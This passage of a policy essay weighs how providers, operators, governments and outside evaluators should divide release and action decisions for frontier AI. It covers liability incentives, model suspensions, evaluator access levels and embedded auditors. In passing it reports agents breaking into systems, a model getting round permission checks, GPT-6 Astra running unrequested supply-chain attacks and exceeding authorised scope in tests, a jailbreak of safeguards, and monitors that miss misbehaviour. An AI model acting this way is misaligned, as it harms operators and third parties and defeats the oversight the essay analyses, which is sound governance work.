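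The panel also had limitations. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts. Only 9 participants said they worked for a frontier AI company, so the providers' own view had little influence on the results. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study, and as a bank it has something to gain if providers carry more of the responsibility. Saeri and colleagues report that the bank reviewed the design but had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting, and there is no particular reason to doubt this.

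Better data would not remove all the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues point out that disputes about who is responsible are largely about values, unlike those about who is vulnerable, which are largely factual. The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect a lot from providers and governments, but a legislator would still need a reason to agree with them.

### The reward for not looking

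A serious objection to any duty that begins when a provider learns of a danger is that it discourages testing, much as fear of liability can discourage monitoring.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. A thorough test costs €4m and is certain to find it if it is there. The law then requires safeguards and a delay that cost the provider €50m. If the provider doesn't test, it expects to pay €5m in compensation for any harm that victims manage to trace back to it. (These numbers are invented too.) Its expected costs are

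with the test: €4m + 30% × €50m = €19m

without the test: €5m

The provider saves €14m by staying ignorant.

Something similar happened in Japan's nuclear power industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Research cited by Kierans and colleagues found a pattern of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in the industry's governance, which let serious safety problems persist while the industry followed its formal procedures. This could happen without anyone lying, as long as people avoided asking certain questions.

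A provider has some reasons to test its model anyway. It hopes to sell the model to programmers, so it wants to know how well the model writes software, and it will learn a good deal from the same tests about the model's ability to attack software. It has much less commercial reason to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological virus. Providers are therefore probably more tempted to avoid testing in biology than in cybersecurity.

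Careful records can also pay for themselves. Kierans and colleagues describe another study of the nuclear industry, which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judged operators on how well they managed risk, not just whether they met the minimum requirements. Good documentation could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. An AI provider might benefit in the same way, but only if insurers and courts know enough to tell good testing from bad.

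Making testing itself a duty is more dependable. Staying ignorant then doesn't protect the provider, because skipping the test is already a breach. In the example, the provider will run the test if the expected penalty for skipping it is more than €14m. If regulators catch only half of the providers that skip the test, the penalty must exceed €28m.

This is an old idea in product liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case brought by an asbestos insulation worker, an American appeals court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field. It also said that manufacturers must test their products and do research in proportion to the danger. A company therefore gained nothing by not knowing about a risk it should have known about. A similar standard would make it harder for an AI provider to leave its own agents' records unread, as Anthropic did for months with the transcripts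 of its agents' break-ins.

The same reasoning applies to operators, on a smaller scale. A bank shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by not reading the provider's warnings. It should have to read them and test its agent with its own tools and permissions, which is much cheaper than testing the underlying model.

But even with a duty to test, a provider can save money by testing badly. Suppose it can meet the duty with a €0.5m test that finds the dangerous capability only one time in ten. Its expected cost is then €6.5m, made up of €0.5m for the test, €1.5m for safeguards and delay, and €4.5m in compensation. If it tests thoroughly, its expected cost is €19m.

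The duty therefore has to cover the quality of the test, including which safeguards the provider must switch off, which tools the model gets, and how much computing time testers must use. Otherwise the provider could test the model with its safeguards on, record a refusal, and have nothing to report.

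## Who should decide on release, and who on a single action?

Even when a provider tests a model thoroughly and reports what it finds, someone still has to make the *release decision*, which is whether others may use the model and with what restrictions. An agent running on that model may later propose to pay a supplier or restart a server, and someone must then make an *action decision* about whether that one act may go ahead. A provider that sees a danger first has a strong claim to a say in the release, but a much weaker claim to a say in the payment.

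The case for giving providers strong authority starts with timing. Before release, a provider can stop a dangerous model by keeping it on its own servers, and it is often the only party that knows enough to act. After release, customers depend on the model, criminals look for ways around its safeguards, and nobody can recall it if the weights are public.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, describes how one provider uses this authority. Every three to six months, the company's specialists draft a report on its models' risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the report is good enough and what to develop or release. If they want to go ahead largely because rival models pose similar dangers, they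 also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the government should also have a say. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes compulsory testing by a qualified third party for models above a certain computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

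Wang calls this essay the clearest public statement of "frontier-provider sovereignty", the view that providers should have privileged authority because they know the models best. This seems wrong, because Amodei would take the final decision on release away from providers. He also worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments. Anthropic's policy is closer to the view Wang describes, but it covers only Anthropic's own models. Neither Amodei in the essay nor Anthropic in its policy claims that a provider should approve a bank's payments.

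Wang's worry is still valid, because providers already decide on single actions whenever their safeguards refuse a request, as Hugging Face's security staff found in July. Providers also rent out harnesses, so the record of what a bank's agent did and who approved it may be stored in the provider's system.

### Wang's ratings and division of decisions

Wang's case for giving operators final authority over their own actions rests on six ratings:

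| Criterion | Provider has final authority | Operator has final authority | Wang's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing the consequences | Weak to moderate | Strong | Operators usually bear the legal and operational consequences |
| Taking account of local circumstances | Moderate | Strong | Contracts, policies and approval chains are facts about the operator |
| Governing across several suppliers' software | Weak | Strong | One provider's controls break down when an organisation mixes systems |
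| Leaving a record for later scrutiny | Moderate | Strong | An operator can keep the approval, the action and the proof together |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Strong | Moderate | Providers see what a model can do earliest |
| Avoiding concentrated power | Weak | Strong | A few companies already hold most frontier capability, and they disclose less than before |

Wang would have the operator decide only whether a concrete action may proceed under the operator's own rules. The "provider / upstream authority" would decide whether to release a capability, scale it up or connect it to dangerous tools, and may even deserve an emergency veto over a catastrophic deployment. Where both kinds of risk are serious, Wang wants "layered dual control", which presumably means that the provider and the operator must both agree.

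Dual control catches more dangerous acts than a single check, but it also stops more legitimate ones. Suppose the provider's check misses 30% of dangerous acts and wrongly stops 2% of legitimate ones, while the bank's check misses 20% and wrongly stops 3%. If they make mistakes independently, the two checks together miss only 6% of dangerous acts but wrongly stop about 5% of legitimate ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for a security test that could bring down a payment network. But a bank that pays 2,000 invoices a day would hold up about 100 of them, compared with 60 if it checked alone.

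### A change to a live system

One of Wang's scenarios concerns a change to a *production* system, one that an organisation uses for real work. An agent might replace a password, edit a configuration, or alter a service that payments depend on. Any of these could affect the organisation's revenue or cause it to breach a regulation.

Suppose the regional bank's agent is about to restart the server that sends out payments. A restart at 3 a.m. on a Sunday might inconvenience nobody, but one at 4 p.m. on payday could delay thousands of salaries. Deciding whether to allow the restart requires knowing how important the server is, what else depends on it, whether staff can undo the change, whether the bank allows changes at that hour, and who has the authority to approve one. The bank knows all of this, while the provider knows almost none of it.

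The bank must also make sure that its approval has some effect. Wang asks whether the software actually holds the action until a reviewer agrees, or merely asks for an opinion while the agent carries on. Wang favours a design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions (PCAA), which attaches a certificate to each action and has five checkpoints. For the restart, they might work like this:

1. *Pre-action admissibility*: the software checks that the agent may propose restarts at all.
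2. *Action open*: it opens a record for this restart.
3. *Assumption capture*: it writes down what the agent is relying on, such as that no payments are in progress.
4. *Approval*: the duty manager agrees or refuses.
5. *Outcome closure*: the software records what happened.

If the payments fail anyway, the bank can find out whether the manager approved a bad plan or the agent relied on something false. The certificate is also meant to still work if the bank changes its model or harness.

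The scenario is a good case for leaving the restart decision to the bank, but it assumes that the agent waits at the fourth checkpoint. An agent that gets round permission checks, as Mythos 5.1 very rarely did, might not wait. The bank needs the provider to tell it about such behaviour, and a harness outside the model's control to enforce the hold. Otherwise the agent may carry out the restart before the manager approves it.

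### Problems with the argument

Wang rated the two arrangements on personal judgement and didn't ask anyone else to score them. The result also depends on how the criteria are weighted. If weak counts as 1, "weak to moderate" as 1.5, moderate as 2 and strong as 3, the operator wins by 17 to 10.5 with equal weights. The provider draws level only if frontier-risk visibility counts 7.5 times as much as each of the other criteria. That weight would be absurd for a decision about an invoice but reasonable for one about a model that can help design a pathogen, so the ratings are little help in choosing between the two arrangements until someone specifies the decision.

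Wang discloses that the paper is closer to the PCAA design than to most alternatives, and that this could bias it towards models like PCAA. The criteria give some reason for concern, because two of them, working across several suppliers' software and leaving a durable record, are what PCAA is designed to do. A provider could in principle offer both. Without these two criteria, frontier-risk visibility would need only 4.5 times the weight of each remaining criterion.

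The argument that operators should decide because they bear the consequences also needs qualifying. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. This is a fair complaint, but it doesn't show they would use more control well. When an operator's mistake hurts its customers, the operator bears only part of the consequences.

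A bigger gap is that Wang never says who the "upstream authority" is. It could be the provider or the state. This matters when the provider wants to release a model and the state wants to stop it, because Wang doesn't specify whose decision stands.

Wang answers the objection that operators are inconsistent. A large bank may have a whole department for approving changes, while a small one has a single overworked employee. Wang would let providers set a minimum for everyone, through standard safeguards and refusals, and leave the rest to each operator. This seems right but incomplete. No uniform rule can determine whether a particular bank's transfer meets that bank's obligations, but a provider's minimum won't make a careless bank check its suppliers' account details. A banking supervisor could require that, and is better placed than a software supplier to inspect the bank.

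Another objection is that operators can't see hidden capabilities, so they don't know what they are approving. Wang replies that this calls for better disclosure, alerts and restricted access to risky capabilities, but doesn't justify handing every decision to the provider.

The reply works for the invoice, but some decisions about actions depend on what the model can do. Giving an agent an account on the payment server may be sensible if the agent can only read reports there, but reckless if it can use the account to break into everything else. The bank has the right to decide, but may decide badly because it doesn't know enough about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the knowledge gap between providers and the organisations that use their models, and that disclosure duties don't adequately deal with responsibility spread over many parties. OpenAI's 29 days of silence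 over the Medicare portal suggest they have a point. Wang's arrangement therefore works only as well as the warnings do, and a bank that can't get a clear answer about a model should give it fewer permissions.

### The pledge to pause

Providers also have a financial interest in releasing their models, while others would bear much of the harm from a bad release. Anthropic once tried to deal with this by binding itself in advance. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model only if the model was far enough below its capability thresholds or had the safeguards those thresholds required. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime, regardless of what its competitors did.

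Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

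Anthropic's explanation is that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the best models.

A careful developer that stops could make the world more dangerous, but only through its effect on other developers. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and two careless ones have a 4% chance each. If the risks are independent, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 8.8%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 7.8%. Stopping raises the total only if it pushes each careless developer's risk above about 4.5%, perhaps because they lose a good example to copy. Nobody has measured whether a pause would do this, and Anthropic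 has a lot to gain from believing that it would.

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and by the end of June it had filed for a stock market listing, in close competition with OpenAI (Bove 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amodei and his colleagues shouldn't be the only judges of whether their pause would do any good, though they may be entirely sincere. Anthropic seems to agree in principle, since its new policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

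*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, is fairly sympathetic. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. But it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to say about itself, and worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

There is also evidence that providers will sometimes give up a release. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Only OpenAI could have made this decision so early, because no customer had used the model.

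But OpenAI made the decision two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while a Senate inquiry was under way. Another escape by its agents would have been extremely embarrassing, and the company might have been less cautious without that pressure. The safest conclusion is that a provider can responsibly use its power to hold back a model, but outsiders can't count on it to do so when caution is expensive and nobody is watching.

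Giving providers authority over actions as well would create a risk that many operators fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 operators has a 1% chance per year of adopting a disastrous rule for its agents. About ten will do so in a typical year, and their customers can switch to other operators. If one equally fallible provider sets the rule for all 1,000, there is a 99% chance each year that none of them has a disastrous rule and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of failures is the same, but when every operator fails together, customers have no other operator to switch to.

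### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also cut off every operator at once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, it received a US government order under export-control law, effective immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

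The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed involved only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It said recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

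Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But Riegler and colleagues point out that officials and Anthropic had no shared way to measure how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do with other models. Without one, officials could reasonably see a broken safeguard while Anthropic saw nothing new. Anthropic and its partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time and without extra expert help.

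The government eased its controls in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic accepted conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence.

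Here the state made the release decision, against the provider's wishes. Operators, who had no part in the dispute and no warning, bore much of the interruption. Wang criticises provider control as "authority without consequence", and the phrase fits the government here at least as well. If the regional bank's invoice agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped working on a Friday evening. The bank could have switched to another Anthropic model, but it would have needed to retest the agent before trusting it with money. A bank that depends on an agent should therefore keep a tested backup model, or staff who can pay invoices by hand.

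Export-control law was also poorly suited to this problem. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Washington had stepped up its oversight of new models, partly because it feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might misuse them. An order based on nationality makes some sense against that threat. But the order itself didn't cover American criminals, who could use a jailbreak just as well, and foreigners with no interest in hacking lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that AI companies and their customers may now need to consider checking users' nationality.

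The history between the government and Anthropic makes the decision harder to judge. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government may have acted purely on the security evidence, but it published too little of that evidence for outsiders to tell. It also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

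Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", rather than claiming the release decision for itself. Amodei adds in his essay that this power needs a limited scope and protection against political favouritism. The June order would probably have caused less trouble under those conditions, because officials would have had to show Anthropic the evidence. The two sides might then have fixed the safeguard without switching off the model.

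### A new capability reaches the bank

Suppose the provider of the model behind the bank's agent is testing a successor. It finds that the new model can break into a common type of payment software, which the bank uses.

The provider decides first, because nobody else has the model. Before it knows exactly how serious the problem is, it should postpone the release, limit which employees can use the model, and report the finding to the government.

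After someone outside the company has checked the tests, the government decides whether the provider may release the model, and to whom. In this case it gives the maker of the payment software early access and blocks a general release for two months. If the law gives the government no such power, the provider has to make this decision too, despite its stake in the outcome.

The software's maker uses the model to find the flaws, writes a repair, and decides when to publish it. The bank has to install the repair before attackers learn about the flaws from it. The bank's agent proposes to install it at 4 p.m. on payday, but the operations manager makes the agent wait until 2 a.m., when a failed installation would do less harm. The provider has no say in the timing, but its warning is why the manager doesn't wait until the weekend.

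Two months later, the government allows a general release. The provider decides which safeguards ordinary customers get. The invoice agent's vendor decides whether to offer the new model, and tests the model with its harness. The bank decides whether to accept the change and what the agent may access. It keeps the daily payment limit unchanged and refuses to give the agent an account on the payment server.

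The bank's security team then asks to use the model with looser safeguards, to attack the bank's own payment system and look for remaining holes. This calls for dual control, where either the provider or the bank can stop the test by refusing. The provider decides whether the team can be trusted with the capability. The bank decides which systems the team may attack, on which night, and who can call off the test.

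The next morning, the invoice agent proposes to pay $40,000 into an account the bank has never used. A bank employee calls the supplier on a number from last year's contract, then decides whether to pay.

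## Can anyone outside the company check what the provider sees?

A government that decides whether a provider may release a model needs reliable test results. If all the results come from the provider, the provider still has a lot of control over the decision, because it chooses which tests to run and what to report. But if outsiders can test the model about as well as the provider's own staff, then seeing the danger first is no longer a good reason to leave the release decision to the provider. The regional bank, which can't test a model with the safeguards removed, could also rely on results from outsiders who can.

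### How much an evaluator can see

Providers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what appropriate access means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which they believe match the code's three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods.

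| Access | What the evaluator gets | Errors it reduces | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model only | The public product with its safeguards on | None before release | Almost none |
| AL1 | Queries before release, a helpful-only version, earlier snapshots, the model's written reasoning, filters that can be switched off | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability | An evaluator could misuse the version without safeguards |
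| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible outputs, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own tests | Missing abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out; being misled by small samples | Evaluators could work out parts of the model's design, and their ways round the safeguards could leak |
| AL3 | AL2 plus the model's internal activations, its filters, and full internal test reports and transcripts | Missing hidden behaviour or deliberate underperformance; taking the company's word for its results | Evaluators could learn enough to help copy the model, and leaked safety data could help attackers |

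The output probabilities in AL2 are useful for rare answers. Suppose evaluators want to know how likely a model is to give one particular dangerous answer, which is five tokens long. The model writes one token at a time, so the chance of the whole answer is the product of the chances of each token, given those before it. If each has a chance of 0.16, the answer has a chance of

0.16^5 ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator who can only ask questions and read replies could ask 1,000 times and still have just a 10% chance of seeing the answer. One who can read the probabilities can calculate the figure directly. This works only for answers that the evaluator can write down in advance, so it helps much less with a cyberattack that could succeed in many different ways.

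One kind of access can't always substitute for another. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only query a model may miss a hidden backdoor, even with a full description of the training data. They think companies could offer AL2 today without much security risk. AL3 is more experimental, and in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Companies could offer AL3 without handing over the weights, because evaluators could work through a restricted interface or at the company's offices.

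Evaluators also need time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. A longer period may delay the release, and the provider may change the model enough in the meantime that the results no longer describe the version customers get. Giving evaluators several snapshots of the model would reduce the risk of outdated results.

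Evaluators have secrets too, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that present arrangements protect those secrets especially poorly. For example, a provider that can read an evaluator's test questions could train its next model to do well on them. A government tester may be unable to send classified questions to a company's servers.

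### GPT-6 Astra, tested inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex and reported in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, gives the number of flags for more serious misbehaviour as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

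On 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began, AISI published an evaluation that pointed the other way. It had tested a pre-release version of Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. (A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people rely on.)

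Both results can be right. OpenAI simulated its employees' everyday programming tasks, while AISI removed a layer of protection and looked at situations in which such an attack was possible. A model can behave better in most work and worse in a few dangerous situations. There was a hint of this in OpenAI's simulation, where Astra received fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials.

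The 29.2% finding gives the regional bank a reason to keep Astra away from passwords it doesn't need and to make a person approve any change to software. A bank that had read only OpenAI's comparison might have given Astra more freedom than it gave Sol. The 29.2% is not the chance that the bank's invoice agent will attack somebody, because that agent has a different task and OpenAI's filters would be on.

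Operators could have used some of this information before the full report came out. Socket was discussing AISI's evaluation by 8 September, five days after the rollout began. It wrote for open-source maintainers, who could become targets of such an attack without being OpenAI's customers. They needed the warning before the release, so a report published on day 25 was late for them.

Outside testers can publish sooner. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. The security firm Irregular also tested Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a sharp increase in the model's ability to attack current software and hardware. This supports OpenAI's account of Astra's capabilities, though AISI's tests complicate the company's account of how the model behaves.

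### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI pledged to do the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information rather than approve whole reports.

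Anthropic's terms had become more generous by 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

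Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

METR had already used deeper access to find weaknesses that no customer could have found, because the systems involved monitor what models do inside the companies. In March it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar findings from a three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research.

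METR has also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report that included an argument about the risk of its models automating AI research. METR examined non-public evidence, including redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. That is a good outcome, but METR's first review came out on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview.

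Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. The evaluators could compare practices across the four companies, each of which would otherwise see only its own.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems were working as their designers intended. The one-page accord doesn't specify how the auditors should do this.

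On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December and set the accord's first firm deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic must each form an internal safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They face no penalty for missing the date.

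A company could meet that deadline with a serious audit, such as hiring a team with AL3 access for a year, or a superficial one, such as paying a consultancy to read its system cards. The task force could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing a minimum level of access and a rule on what auditors may publish.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
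| METR, at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR pays its own staff; Anthropic provides access | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR, at this early stage |
| Auditor under the accord | Each company | Probably the company | The accord has no rule on this |

None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can warn the company and, if the terms allow it, everyone else. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its concerns and hope that Anthropic, its customers or the government will act on them.

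Officials may want more than voluntary audits. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, and Clayton said it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that a bill under revision in Congress may also require some audits.

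### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months by August, so it could operate without free tokens, but it would still need the companies' permission to evaluate unreleased models.

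METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but the work took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They deserve credit for admitting this, and other evaluators probably feel the same pressure.

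Faculty has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture, Faculty's parent company, for the first phase of the work, and Clubic reports that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Even if Faculty's staff are honest, a harsh report could put a valuable business relationship at risk. Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such evaluations. This seems right, especially if whoever pays also chooses the evaluator.

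The choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each one has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If a public body assigns one at random, the model passes 20% of the time. But if the company can hire five evaluators in turn and publish only a favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the model is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

if they make their mistakes independently. There is no evidence that any AI company has done this. To rule it out, companies could announce each evaluator's name before the work begins and let the evaluator publish its conclusion whatever it is.

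Critics also question METR's independence for reasons that have little to do with money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic, and other critics point out that METR came out of the AI safety movement, which has close ties to Anthropic. Evaluators who share a company's assumptions may overlook the same things the company does. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence against this, but using evaluators with different backgrounds would protect better than looking for one with no connections.

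### Too few people, and too much to read

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

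Krell is right about the amount of reading. Suppose six evaluators searched Anthropic's 481 million transcripts for the four break-ins, each reading 200 a day for 100 days. They would read 120,000 transcripts, or 0.025% of them. If they chose transcripts at random and each break-in appeared in only one transcript, they would have about a 0.1% chance of finding at least one of the four.

Evaluators therefore need to use the provider's search tools and check whether they work. If evaluators plant 50 examples of misbehaviour and the monitor catches only 30, they can estimate how much similar misbehaviour the monitor misses across all 481 million transcripts without reading many of them. So METR's three-week attacks on monitoring systems may be a better use of scarce experts than another set of capability tests.

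Experts are scarce partly because AI companies hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, argues that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. By the time the report came out, one of its 18 writers and advisers had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI. Public money for evaluators would help only if it paid enough to keep some experts outside the companies.

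Efforts to prevent leaks can make the shortage worse. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working inside two AI companies at once. Under that rule, six companies that each needed a team of six would need 36 experts. METR instead does not share its embedded team's work with its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. This uses fewer people, but the company has to trust METR to keep the teams apart.

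That trust has to extend to METR's computer security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. METR has outside experts advise on its security, runs security tests and audits at least once a year, and escalates alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. These are sensible precautions, but a thief who wanted several companies' secrets might still find it easier to attack their shared evaluator than to attack each company.

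Tests can also harm uninvolved people, as happened when AISI connected Mythos 5 to the live internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them with new requirements for the testers. The pause was a reasonable response to the incidents, but while it lasted, outsiders couldn't check the models' most worrying skills. A secure government testing site would make such interruptions less likely.

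### What an employee can add

Evaluators can ask for documents only if they have some idea that the documents exist. An outsider reading OpenAI's capability scores in May would have had no reason to ask about the agents' improvised message board. A member of the internal team that noticed the board could have mentioned it in a five-minute conversation.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's embedded team as they would with a colleague who works on risk. METR wants developers to also allow private staff interviews. Privacy matters because another measure under discussion would have company employees observe evaluators at work, and an engineer who thinks her manager is hiding a problem is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague.

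She also needs protection from losing her job, and someone to report to who can check what she says. Evaluators have asked for similar protection. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

An employee can be mistaken or know only some of the facts. For example, some staff reportedly think their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous, and an evaluator with access to the same models and records could check whether they are right. If an employee's tip narrowed the search from 481 million transcripts to 5,000, the six evaluators in the example could read all 5,000 in about four days.

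## How do present laws divide the duties?

Laws on frontier AI give providers most of the duties to test and report. The reports go mainly to governments, so an operator may never see them. None of the regimes in this table requires a provider to get permission before releasing a model.

| Regime | Who must test? | Who must tell whom, and how fast? | Who may stop a release? | What must the operator do? |
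|---|---|---|---|---|
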